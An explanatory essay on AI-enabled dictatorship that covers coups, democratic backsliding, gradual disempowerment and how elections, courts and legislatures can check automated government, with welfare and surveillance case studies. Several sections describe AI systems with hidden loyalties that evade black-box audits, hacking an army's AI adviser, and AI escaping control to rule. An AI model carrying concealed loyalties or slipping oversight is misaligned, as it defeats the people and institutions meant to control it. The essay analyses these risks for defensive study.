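# Democratic remedies against an AI dictatorship, and when resistance outside the law is justified

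## What is an AI dictatorship, and what counts as resisting it?

An AI dictatorship is rule by one human or a small group of people who keep power largely through AI systems and whom no election, court or legislature can remove or restrain. The AI systems do work that earlier dictators needed soldiers, police, censors and clerks to do. No current government clearly fits this definition, since even the most computerised autocracies still depend on human staff. Researchers treat it as a future possibility because every dictatorship so far has depended on large numbers of people who could stop cooperating, and AI may reduce that dependence.

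The subject draws on recent writing about how AI could concentrate power and much older writing about what people may do about a ruler they cannot lawfully remove. Hobbes and Kant rejected revolution, Locke defended it, and the debate continues. Democratic remedies fall between ordinary politics and revolution. They are the lawful ways to restrain or remove a government: elections, legislation, impeachment, courts, federalism, a free press, lawful protest and strikes.

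### What an AI dictatorship is not

Rule by an AI system is a separate danger. If AI systems pursued their own goals and took control, citizens would have no human ruler to vote out, prosecute or bargain with. A coup by humans could also lead to AI rule. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought on how a small group could seize a state, considers a usurper whose AI systems only appear obedient. Such a coup might succeed until the systems took power themselves.

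Whether a ruler could do without broad human cooperation is a better test of an AI dictatorship than whether the ruler has bought cameras and face-recognition software. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems that governments use for policing, surveillance or war in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It separates authoritarianism as a type of regime from authoritarian practices, which can occur under any regime, and finds features that enable such practices in democracies and autocracies alike. Owning such tools is therefore not enough to make a government an AI dictatorship. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky, in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared records across more than 150 official databases and identified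 8,700 officials whom it linked to embezzlement or to favours for relatives. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored, which shows that the state still depended on them.

In *Will AI turn voters into livestock?* (2026), the Estonian political scientist Mari-Liis Jakobson expects candidates to promise an AI-powered state that handles applications in minutes, drafts laws or even runs whole agencies. A country could do all of this and remain a democracy, provided that voters could still replace the people who direct the systems and courts could overrule them. Jakobson worries that the systems might grow too complex for anyone to check, and she wants humans to keep making the political decisions. According to Gunitsky, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will take over half of federal government operations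 within two years. The software might be much the same as Estonia's, but voters in the Emirates cannot dismiss the people in charge of it.

### Three routes to it

The sudden route is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power by using AI for work that once needed many human supporters. Mature democracies rarely suffer military coups, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to do the same. Forethought describes four ways in which automated forces could remove that protection. The chain of command might give one person's orders too much weight; developers might build in a hidden loyalty; an attacker might hack the machines; or someone might secretly build a private force. A coup would not require automating the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening. *The three main doctrines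 on the future of AI* (2025) uses the phrase "snap coups" for the extreme case, in which whoever controls a superintelligent system could subvert any political or military authority. This route remains a forecast. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that it would take AI far more capable than the systems of that time, and three of the four ways it describes also assume that armies have already deployed autonomous weapons widely.

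Democratic backsliding is the step-by-step weakening of democratic checks by a legitimately elected government. Governments often hold legal powers that they lack the staff to use in full. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use them, for instance to enforce the law strictly against opponents and leniently against friends. AI could also replace officials who might refuse or report an improper order, including those in bodies that check the executive, such as electoral commissions. In Forethought's illustrative scenario, a head of state centralises AI development on grounds of national security, wins landslides with precisely targeted messages, takes selected opponents to court, blames a staged cyberattack on a foreign power to justify emergency rule, and finally dissolves the legislature. Most of the early steps have some legal justification, so opponents would struggle to say when democracy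 ended.

An AI dictatorship could also emerge slowly, without anyone abolishing democratic institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If AI came to supply most of the revenue, labour and force, that pressure would fade, and elections could continue while deciding less and less. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described how this might look in the United States. In her scenario, small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems biased towards the technology companies that run them. Hardly anyone has a job, and the candidate who promises the best handouts wins. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs determine foreign policy, investment and much of what the public believes.

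Only some versions of this slow loss end in an AI dictatorship. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a drift that requires no plotter and could leave a country that nobody really governs, whereas in Hadshar's story oligarchs rule. The voters in her story are also growing richer and are mostly content. That matters for the ethics of resistance because the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who writes on revolution, reserves the term "resolute severe tyranny" for a wholly undemocratic regime that persistently violates basic human rights and cannot be reformed. An oligarchy with comfortable citizens and working elections might never meet that description, even after those citizens had lost all control over it.

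### How far has a government gone?

Two of these routes have no obvious point at which the dictatorship is complete, so a test of four questions is useful. Can the government lose an election? Must it obey a court? Can its enforcers refuse orders? Can its opponents organise?

Losing an election means leaving office and letting the winner govern. Viktor Orbán, a defender of "illiberal democracy", had ruled Hungary for 16 years when he conceded defeat in April 2026, as AFP's *Orban loses vote to pro-Europe newcomer* (2026) reported. *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a brief by the pro-democracy campaign network D-Hub, reports that Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 55.3% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats in parliament. According to blue News' *Orban calls Magyar and congratulates him on his election victory* (2026), this two-thirds majority allowed Magyar to amend the constitution and replace officials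 whom Orbán had appointed; with a smaller majority, the Constitutional Court could have blocked his reforms. A government can thus leave office after an election and still leave its successor unable to govern. Hungary also shows how hard it is to know in advance whether a government can be voted out, since the only conclusive evidence is a defeat that it accepts.

Whether courts constrain a government depends on what happens in the cases it badly wants to win, because a ruler gives up little by obeying courts in small matters. Sania and colleagues call accountability procedures that lack meaningful enforcement "symbolic safeguards". A court is one of these if its judges approve everything brought before them or if officials ignore their rulings.

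Enforcers are the soldiers, police and officials, or the machines replacing them, who carry out a government's orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* explains that human enforcers limit a ruler in two ways. Individuals and units can refuse particular orders, and the security forces as a whole can overthrow the government or stand aside while others do. Surveillance alone does not remove this limit, because a regime's henchmen can still shirk, defect or disobey, as Jie (Jason) Lian argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026). An AI dictatorship would differ from earlier dictatorships most in how much the ruler depends on human enforcers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if AI that followed the dictator's commands performed the key functions of the state, the dictator would no longer have to fear desertion. Gunitsky doubts that the dependence on people would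 vanish, and expects it to shift to the engineers who maintain the AI systems.

Opponents can organise if they can find one another, meet, raise money and agree on a plan. Tisza campaigned through more than 2,500 semi-autonomous local groups, by D-Hub's count. A government able and willing to break up those groups might have ended the contest long before polling day. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an essay on AI and authoritarian rule, suggests that the damage could begin without police action if AI companionship displaced human company and deepened existing social divisions.

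Each answer is a matter of degree, and the four can differ. A president may defy the courts while commanding an army that would never fire on a crowd. The last two questions matter most when the answers to the first two are bad, because an annulled election or an ignored judgment can still lead to the ruler's fall if crowds gather and soldiers hesitate. A regime is an AI dictatorship when the answer to all four questions is clearly no and AI is much of the reason.

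Entrenchment is a further step, reached when nobody inside the country can realistically remove the regime. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly counts the disempowerment of humanity as permanent only when people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. The definition specifies "inside the country" because outsiders sometimes remove a regime. Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies, as Hadshar pointed out to Qureshi, so its fall is poor evidence that Germans could have ended it themselves.

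### From the ballot to armed revolt

People can oppose a government in many ways, whether or not it has reached that point. The table orders these actions roughly from the most ordinary to the most drastic.

| Response | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Replacing the government at an election | Hungarians voted Orbán out in April 2026. |
| Lawsuit | Asking a court to stop or reverse a government's act | In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a Dutch system that combined official records to flag likely welfare fraud. |
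| Lawful strike | Withholding labour within the limits of the law | French public-sector strikes in late 1995 led Alain Juppé's government to drop its changes to public-sector pensions. |
| Civil disobedience | Public, nonviolent, conscientious lawbreaking meant to change a law or policy | Gandhi openly broke the British salt law in India in 1930. |
| Uncivil disobedience | Principled lawbreaking that is covert, evasive, coercive or destructive | Members of the Underground Railroad secretly helped enslaved Americans to escape. |
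| Nonviolent revolution | Forcing out a government by unarmed action outside the constitution | Mass protests in Manila, with defecting soldiers on their side, drove out Ferdinand Marcos in 1986. |
| Armed revolt | Fighting the government's forces | Hungarian insurgents fought the communist state and Soviet troops in 1956, and lost. |

Voting, lawsuits and lawful strikes are democratic remedies. Everything from civil disobedience onwards is extra-legal resistance, meaning opposition that breaks the law or bypasses constitutional procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Revolution* notes that resistance may target a single law or policy, whereas rebellion rejects the government's authority altogether. Revolution goes further and tries to replace the government by forceful means outside the constitution, with or without violence. The encyclopedia defines "constitution" broadly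 to include any basic rules on which enough members of a group coordinate, such as a bargain among generals. On that reading, people who overthrow a junta are revolutionaries even if the junta has abolished every written law.

The table's lines between legal and illegal resistance, and between violent and nonviolent resistance, are not sharp. Legality depends on who makes the law, so a strike that is routine in one country is a crime in another, and a dictator can outlaw a lawful protest by decree. During a coup, resistance may even be legal. When putschists seized Berlin in March 1920, German workers held a general strike to defend the legal government, and the putsch collapsed within days. Germany's present constitution gives all Germans a right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available. Violence is also hard to define. The encyclopedia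 notes that a general strike, a blocked highway or a disabled power grid may each cause deaths, even though none involves gunfire.

### Two meanings of "non-democratic"

Critics often call resistance outside democratic procedure "non-democratic". They may mean that it is illegal or that it lacks majority support, and either can be true without the other.

Poland's communist government outlawed the trade union Solidarity in 1982, and the union's members broke the law by carrying on underground. In June 1989, at the first national election Solidarity could contest, its candidates won 99 of the 100 Senate seats, so the union had a better claim to speak for Poles than the government that had banned it.

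Richard and Mildred Loving, by contrast, used an entirely lawful remedy. They challenged Virginia's ban on interracial marriage in court, and the US Supreme Court struck it down in 1967, when most Americans still disapproved of such marriages.

Resistance to a dictatorship can be criticized as illegal or as minority rule. The first objection loses much of its force where the ruler writes the laws and controls the judges. The second still needs an answer, because a small group that overthrows a dictator may go on to govern without anyone's consent, and under a dictatorship there is no honest count of how many people support the group.

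The first question is whether lawful means can stop an AI dictatorship, either while it is forming or once it is in place. The second is what citizens may do if lawful means cannot stop it. The first is mostly a matter of evidence and the second of ethics, but the answer to the second depends on the first, because the case for breaking the law is much weaker where a vote, a lawsuit or a strike would still work.

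## Why might AI free a government from the people it rules?

Lawful remedies and illegal resistance both depend on people whose cooperation the government needs. A court order takes effect because officials carry it out, and a strike puts pressure on the government because work stops. A government with AI systems that could do these people's work could ignore the order and outlast the strike. This argument combines an old claim about why rulers need people with a newer one about how far AI could replace them.

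### What rulers have needed from people

Rulers need soldiers and police to use force, and they can refuse. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig while the East German security forces stood aside, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Some of the troops sent to South Korea's parliament in December 2024 were also reluctant to use force. A commander can replace one soldier who refuses, but a ruler who fears that whole units will refuse together may never give the order.

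War also gave ordinary people bargaining power. *Tearing at the Seams?* (Moritz von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arose and lasted, notes that most European countries that adopted universal suffrage did so around major wars. Leaders found it easier to raise large armies when they offered political rights to the people who would serve in them. A ruler with obedient autonomous weapons would not need to win over recruits or fear a mutiny.

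Officials carry out a ruler's orders to make arrests, payments and permits happen, and they can delay, warn the press or resign. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general, Elliot Richardson, and his deputy resigned instead of obeying. The next official in line obeyed, but the resignations helped cause an outcry that forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and he left office within a year. An AI system in Richardson's place could have carried out the order without alerting anyone.

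Workers supply the goods and most of the tax revenue a government runs on. Strikes by Iranian oil workers in the autumn of 1978 cut off much of the shah's export income, and he left the country in January 1979. Taxpayers also have power, though it is less visible. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the political scientist Margaret Levi, who found that states collect taxes mainly because most people comply without constant coercion. The paper also draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly to argue more broadly that states serve the people they need. Even autocracies had to educate their workers, and in South Korea and Taiwan this helped bring about democracy two generations later. Von Knebel sees a weakness in the argument about schooling, because the gains took decades to arrive and were spread so widely that a single factory owner had little reason to pay for them.

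*Gradual Disempowerment* treats oil-rich "rentier states" as a preview of what automation could do. A government that lives on oil income can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing the public, so it can more easily ignore the public. But the comparison is limited because even an oil state needs people to pump the oil, as Iran's strikers showed. A government that lived on taxes from highly automated companies might face no workforce able to cut off its income.

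Rulers' dependence on people has never guaranteed that they would treat them decently. Stalin needed workers and soldiers, yet his government killed millions of Soviet citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that societies which relied on people have committed atrocities, but argues that people kept some influence over those societies, which eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. AI could remove both that influence and the threat of collapse.

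### How a usurper could do without supporters

"AI-Enabled Coups", a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful AI capabilities.

A leader could openly build a loyal AI workforce by citing his ordinary authority. In one of the report's scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they obey him. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders, but never settle which comes first. The robots will therefore carry out some illegal orders, including orders that could make a coup possible, even if nobody was planning one when the army bought the robots. A better rule is hard to write because leaders do have legitimate authority, and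 in a constitutional crisis the people with authority disagree about what the law requires.

AI systems with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. Forethought thinks the head of an AI company is most likely to arrange this. A company head could tell obedient AI engineers to build the loyalty into the next generation of systems, and those systems could pass it on to their successors until ministries and armies were using them. A few compromised systems could supply an entire workforce, without the one-by-one recruitment a spy service needs.

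Exclusive access means that a few people control AI far more capable than anyone else's. Forethought expects advanced AI to be good at weapons design, hacking, persuasion and political strategy. In one of its scenarios, which doesn't require robots, most of an army's officers rely on the same AI adviser. A few conspirators with clearance to use the strongest hacking tools break into it and use it to tell everyone that a coup already has broad support. Coups often succeed by looking inevitable, so officers who believe the message have a reason to go along.

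Each of these dangers makes the others worse. A company head who alone controlled the best AI engineers could plant a hidden loyalty in AI systems that no outside auditor had the skill to find. A president who alone had the best AI advice could ask how to get loyal systems into the army. As remedies, Forethought proposes rules for AI systems, audits, and wider sharing of AI capabilities.

### Losing control without a coup

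*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slower process, in which governments would adopt AI because rival states were doing so, because it handled administration faster and more cheaply, and because AI systems, if a government could control them, would not take bribes or build factions of their own. Many people might welcome the early results, since crime and petty corruption could fall and public services could improve. But politicians would come to depend on AI to draft, apply and explain laws, and a citizen who wanted to contest a decision might need another AI system just to understand it. Companies that profited from automation would also have the money and the motive to lobby against limits on it, so citizens' loss of economic influence would speed up their loss of political influence.

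The rich could also have less reason to accept democracy. Poorer voters can use elections to tax the rich, who stand to lose more as the wealth gap widens. In the past, the rich also gained from democracy because they needed those voters as workers and soldiers. Von Knebel argues that automation could widen the wealth gap and end that need, leaving the rich with more to lose from democracy and less to gain. They might still pay for basic services to keep the public content, as the Gulf monarchies do. He suspects that such autocracies could be the most stable of all, because many of their subjects would support them.

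Hadshar also told Qureshi that existing checks on power developed over centuries to restrain people who work at human speed, and that leaders with vast AI workforces might simply get around them. Money would also buy power more directly. A billionaire today has to find willing people with the right skills, and large organisations become hard to run. AI systems would take on any task, and their owner could make more of them by paying for more computing power. Hadshar expects journalists and courts, which are supposed to check the powerful, to need AI to sort through a flood of information. A biased system could then weaken a supreme court without anyone changing the court's legal powers.

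Qureshi objected that people who had campaigned for decades to win the vote would never agree to give it up. Hadshar accepted this for countries like the United States, but replied with her story of contented voters and ruling oligarchs, which shows how the right to vote could lose its force without anyone repealing it. The story does not fully explain why no politician would win votes by promising to take power back from the oligarchs. To prevent this, the oligarchs would need almost complete control over who could stand for office and what voters heard about them.

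In the post *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar also considers the argument that one person is unlikely to end up in charge without deliberately grabbing power. If so, slow erosion would be more likely to lead to an oligarchy, or make a later coup easier, than to put a single dictator in charge.

Even an oligarchy need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that anyone who predicts that concentrated power will permanently disempower people must also explain why the available ways to correct this would fail. One explanation is that the ruler would no longer need the people who could correct him. This holds only if AI can do enough of their work, the ruler's opponents lack comparable AI, the ruler can rely on his own AI, and only people's usefulness protects their rights.

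### How much work would AI have to take over?

A few automated battalions might be enough for a coup, but keeping power takes more automation. To outlast the general strike of March 1920, the putschists in Berlin would have needed machines to run the power stations, railways and ministries.

A ruler could automate in stages, relying on human allies at first and replacing them later. Forethought warns that AI could replace even a coup leader's closest supporters. Supporters who saw this coming would have a strong reason to turn on the ruler while he still needed them, so partial automation could be dangerous for the ruler too.

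Citizens would lose influence gradually. A strike that halves a country's output can bring down a government, but one that cuts it by a twentieth may be only a nuisance. Rulers are still far from being able to ignore strikes. In the United States, pay for work has made up around 60% of economic output for over a century, according to *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The idea that AI will replace whole armies and workforces is still a forecast. So far, governments use AI to extend the reach of their staff, as in the six policing, surveillance and military systems that Sania and colleagues compared. In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours considers it "decently likely" that AI will replace human workers. Von Knebel thinks that drones will reduce armies' need for people but won't replace them entirely in the near term. The studies he cites for this date from 2010 and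 2014, so they are weak evidence about the drones of 2026. Hadshar said in December 2025 that if AI never advanced beyond the systems of that time, she would expect only a moderate concentration of power, like those that have happened before.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts for assuming that technical progress will continue without interruption. A halt partway could help workers. If AI did most jobs but people still had to repair machines or run the electricity grid, a strike by those people would stop everything that depended on them. But they would be a much smaller group than today's workforce, so a ruler could more easily pay them off or watch them.

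### Could one group keep the best AI to itself?

Forethought accepts that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had equally powerful AI, because other people could use theirs to resist. But it gives several reasons to expect that some groups will have more powerful AI than others. It cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027, which few organisations can afford. The first company whose AI could do AI research might then pull far ahead of its rivals. A government might also merge the leading projects into one for national security. Within a company, many researchers need access to the strongest models today, but once AI had replaced those researchers, the executives could keep the models to themselves.

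This description only partly fits the world of 2026. A few companies build the most capable systems, but several of them still compete, and none has the long and decisive lead described in the most extreme coup scenarios. Yet competition between companies would do little to restrain a government that could buy from all of them or compel them all to cooperate.

Wider access to AI could strengthen citizens. Hadshar suggested to Qureshi that AI tools might help a majority coordinate faster than ever, although plotters could use the same tools. Von Knebel suggests that if autonomous weapons spread beyond governments, rulers might again have reason to fear the public and share power with it, but the weapons would also reach criminals and terrorists.

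### Could a ruler trust the machines?

The legal scholar Scott Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, and that autocrats underestimate this danger. These states control people with threats and appeals to loyalty, and neither works on software. A court cannot jail an AI agent, which can copy itself or move across borders, and any devotion it shows to the ruling party is only simulated. The regime would also have to manage large numbers of resentful citizens who had lost their jobs.

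A ruler needs the machines to obey, whether or not their loyalty is sincere, so Veitch's point about simulated loyalty is less damaging than it sounds. Human guards and generals have sincere feelings, and some have killed or overthrown the rulers they served. His worry about control is more serious, because a ruler may be unable to check whom the machines obey.

In April 2025 Forethought described the deception that developers could then train into AI systems as basic and easy to discover. But *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors seldom detected hidden loyalties that researchers had given to AI models of three sizes. The auditors tested the models without examining their inner workings. They did better when they knew whom the models served, but detection was still low overall. Checking the training data for tampered examples worked reliably, but only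 an auditor with access to the data can do that. The experiment suggests that a dictator who bought AI from a company could have as much trouble finding a hidden loyalty as a democracy would. The researchers built these models for the test, so the result does not show that anyone has planted such a loyalty in a system that an army or ministry uses.

Hacking is another danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a cyberattack could give the attacker control of an automated army, not just disable it. By contrast, a general who wants to turn a human army against its ruler has to persuade a great many soldiers.

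None of this would necessarily help citizens. A rival general, a foreign government or the company that made a dictator's robots might capture them. If the AI systems escaped everyone's control, the result would be rule by AI. Unemployed citizens' resentment alone would not threaten the regime, since they would have lost the power to strike along with their jobs. A ruler's distrust of machines is more likely to protect people early on, if it persuades him to keep human officers who can still refuse orders. Gunitsky expects rulers to come to depend on engineers, which is less reassuring. Engineers can also refuse orders, but a ruler could watch and reward a small group of them far more closely than a mass army.

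### Do democracies rest on more than bargaining power?

If people won political rights only because they were useful to their rulers, they could lose those rights once they stop being useful. The historical evidence for this is mixed. Von Knebel cites research suggesting that elites in Britain, France, Sweden and Germany extended the vote to prevent unrest, but he concludes that fear of being overthrown was probably not the main force behind modern democracy. He notes, among other evidence, that countries with heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned about 15 guns per 100 people in 2007, yet they still needed NATO's air power to remove Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. But gun ownership is a poor measure of how much a government has to fear from its people, as the unarmed marchers in Leipzig showed.

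The connection between war and voting rights also has exceptions. Swiss women won the national vote in 1971, in a country at peace whose army conscripted only men. Von Knebel himself warns that modern democracy is too recent, and the cases too few, to separate its causes with much confidence. He also focused on changes that rulers started or helped along and left out revolutions, which makes the choices of elites look more important.

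Democracy has had advantages for elites. One study von Knebel cites found that economic output per person rose by about 20% after countries became democratic. Democracies have also won an unusually large share of their wars and handled complicated information better than Soviet central planners did. Elites might keep democracy for these reasons even if they no longer needed voters. Von Knebel expects automation to erode these advantages too. He thinks the advantage in handling information is the most likely to disappear, because AI could let a central government process data that would have overwhelmed Soviet planners.

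Outside pressure has also restrained governments. Hadshar told Qureshi that the Soviet Union fell partly because it was visibly losing a competition with countries run differently. A regime that dominated the whole world would have no such competitor. She also raised the possibility that several regimes could divide up the world and have AI systems enforce the deal for ever, but said it was unclear whether the technology would allow this.

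Existing democracies may be sturdier than the comparison with rentier states implies. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered a giant oil field in 1969, and it has remained one despite enormous oil income. But Norway still needed its people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, so its experience does not show what would happen if a government needed them for none of these things.

Pensioners are a closer comparison. Most of them neither work nor fight, yet democracies let them vote and pay them pensions, partly because of shared beliefs about fairness and partly because most people expect to grow old. But other people in these democracies still work, fight and pay taxes. No country has tested whether political rights would last if almost everyone were in the pensioners' position.

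Beliefs about fairness and democracy can restrain a ruler when the people he relies on hold them. Soldiers who think the army should stay out of politics can disobey a president who orders them to close the legislature. If machines replaced those soldiers, the same principle would restrain the president only if the developers had built it into the machines and he could not remove it.

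## Can elections, legislatures and courts stop a government that rules through AI?

A vote, a budget cut or a court ruling restrains a government only if officials, police and soldiers act on it. These remedies can also fail earlier, if the people who might use them learn of an abuse too late or never. AI could help a government evade them at either stage.

### What each channel needs

Elections restrain a government because ministers who fear defeat try to please voters, and because officials start taking orders from the winner after polling day. This works only if rivals can campaign, voters know roughly what the government has done, and someone counts the votes honestly and makes the loser leave. In Venezuela in July 2024, opposition volunteers collected tally sheets from more than four-fifths of the voting machines. The sheets showed that Edmundo González had beaten President Nicolás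 Maduro by about two to one, but the electoral council declared Maduro the winner, the army backed him, and González went into exile. Maduro kept power until American forces seized him in January 2026.

AI might help a ruler win or falsify votes, but it could matter most when a ruler who has lost an election has to hand over power. Police officers usually serve a new government as they served the old one, because they owe obedience to the office and know that the new government will pay them. An automated force would obey the new government only if its developers had designed it to obey whoever holds the office and the defeated ruler could not keep control of it.

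A legislature can refuse funding, change the law, question ministers and remove a leader. In 1973 the US Congress cut off funds for bombing Cambodia from 15 August, and the bombing stopped that day. A decade later, officials in the Reagan administration got round a ban on funding rebels in Nicaragua by secretly selling arms to Iran and giving the rebels some of the profits. AI could make such evasion easier. A leader who no longer needed thousands of salaried staff would need less money from the legislature, and a friendly company might supply the AI on credit. But data centres and robots are expensive, so legislators would keep some leverage until the government had bought them.

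Legislators also need to know what the government is doing. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) argues that public bodies routinely use algorithms to allocate benefits, process immigration claims and assess criminal risk without legislative authorisation. The paper proposes that every system performing public functions should have a basis in law. This would bring more decisions before legislators but achieve little where the ruler's party has a majority and approves whatever he wants. Impeachment has a similar weakness, because it usually requires votes from the leader's own side.

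Courts can act only when someone brings a case, and that person must usually show that the government has harmed them, which secrecy can make impossible. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs, including Amnesty International, could not prove that anyone was monitoring them. Four months later Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents showing that the agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk. The American Civil Liberties Union could now show that its own records were among them. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Congress had never authorised the programme, and Congress voted to end it the next month.

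Even with proof, a court may be too slow. An automated system can cut off benefits or block bank accounts in an afternoon, while a judgment may take years. An AI system that obeyed only the executive would then ignore the judgment. But if developers built government systems to comply with court orders, a judge could depend on them more than on a reluctant police chief.

Regional governments restrain a central one mainly by withholding their own staff. In 1997 the US Supreme Court ruled that the federal government could not make local police run background checks on gun buyers, and some states have relied on the same principle to keep their officers out of federal immigration enforcement. Refusal is effective because state and local governments employ most of the country's police. It would be less effective if federal agencies could find people without help from those police. Sania and colleagues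 report that informal sharing of data from Flock Safety cameras has already let federal agencies get around state laws on licence-plate records.

Mei and Broyde propose letting local bodies reject algorithmic tools, along with any federal money tied to them. But a right to refuse is only useful if the central government respects it. In July 1932 Germany's chancellor, Franz von Papen, used an emergency decree to depose the government of Prussia, where about three-fifths of Germans lived. Prussia's ministers had a large police force but went to court instead. Three months later the court restored some of their formal rights but left Papen's appointees in control of the police.

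The press cannot compel anyone to act, but it can give facts to people who have that power, and it depends on insiders for those facts. An agency that replaced its analysts with AI would have fewer people who might do what Snowden did. James Ball, a journalist who worked on the Snowden reporting for the *Guardian*, recalls in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) that after some initial outrage the world largely shrugged. This understates the response to the leak about phone records, which led to a court ruling and a change in the law within two years. Ball is more convincing when he says that the NSA of that time could not analyse everything it collected, a limit that AI is removing.

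### Where lawful channels corrected automated government

Australia and the Netherlands have both had to undo automated welfare decisions. In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. A separate Dutch programme, SyRI, flagged likely welfare fraud.

| Programme | People harmed | What corrected it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | About 433,000 people, whom the government unlawfully billed for at least A$1.76 billion | A Federal Court case that the government conceded in November 2019, then a class action and a public inquiry | Over four years from the first trials in 2015 to the court's order |
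| SyRI, Netherlands | No reliable count; authorities used it in a handful of poorer neighbourhoods | A lawsuit by civil-rights groups and others, which they won in February 2020 | About two years from the start of the lawsuit, and over five from the rules that set up the system |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | More than 40,000 parents whom the state has since recognised as victims | Journalists, individual members of parliament and a parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 | More than a decade from the earliest cases |

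Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, the calculation would show her earning A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she had earned nothing. She would therefore appear to owe money. The agency then expected her to prove that she did not, sometimes with payslips from years before.

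The government kept the legal question out of the courts for years. From 2017, a tribunal that reviewed individual decisions found that several of these debts had no legal basis. An appeal would have produced a binding ruling, but the department did not appeal and kept billing other people. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government cancelled it before the judge could decide. It finally conceded that the method was unlawful in a second case, brought by Deanna Amato. Voters also helped, because the government they elected in 2022 set up the royal commission that exposed how officials had ignored legal warnings. In September 2025, ten years after the scheme began, that government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

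The SyRI case is the clearest success for a court. Parliament had approved SyRI, but judges in The Hague found that it violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could check how it chose people. The government accepted the ruling without appealing.

In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, the courts contributed to the harm. The tax authority made parents repay a whole year's benefit over small errors such as a missing signature, and from 2013 it used a risk-scoring model that counted the lack of Dutch nationality as a warning sign. The country's highest administrative court upheld the full-repayment rule until October 2019. Reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept investigating, as did two members of parliament, Renske Leijten of the opposition and Pieter Omtzigt of a governing party. The cabinet resigned in January 2021 after an inquiry into the scandal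 reported, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later.

Having several ways to challenge the government helped, because each of them failed in some case. The Dutch parliament approved SyRI, and a court stopped it. In the childcare benefits scandal, the courts approved the injustice and parliament exposed it. These examples are encouraging, but the conditions were easy. The systems were far simpler than the AI of 2026, and an accountant could have found the flaw in Robodebt by hand. The governments obeyed the courts when they lost. They also had less at stake than the head of an AI dictatorship, who would be defending his own power and perhaps his freedom. They were defending budget savings and their reputations, and Rutte could admit a disaster and remain prime minister.

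### Why security systems are harder to control

Welfare claimants learn by letter that the state has made a decision about them, while people on a police watchlist may never find out. Of the six systems that Sania and colleagues compared, officials formally dismantled only one, a welfare-fraud model called SlimmeCheck. Amsterdam built it, found in testing that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and dropped it after a series of bias audits. The Israeli army has reportedly stopped using Lavender, which recommended people in Gaza as military targets, but nobody has confirmed this. The other four, all used for policing or surveillance, are still expanding.

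According to the paper, systems under central executive control, especially in security agencies and armies, often escape formal oversight altogether. Moscow's metro introduced Sfera as a way to pay fares by face recognition. By 2022 the authorities had used it to detain 141 people over protests, and former protesters described being arrested before public holidays, before they had done anything. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data did not protect them because it exempts intelligence and law-enforcement agencies.

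Oversight can also exist in name only. The Israeli army said its analysts checked each of Lavender's recommendations against international law, but according to investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues, they spent about 20 seconds on each one and checked only that the target was a man. Minow (2026), in *Reclaiming Freedom While Democracy Decays and AI Surges*, compares the passivity that autocrats encourage with the deference people show to AI. The parallel is loose, since someone who defers to a chatbot can stop using it, but the Lavender reports describe people with the power to kill showing the kind of deference she fears.

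It is harder to tell who is responsible for a surveillance system when many organizations use it. Businesses, homeowners' associations and police forces all use Flock's cameras, so no single official can switch the network off. Police must record why they search Flock's database, but many give reasons too vague for an auditor to check.

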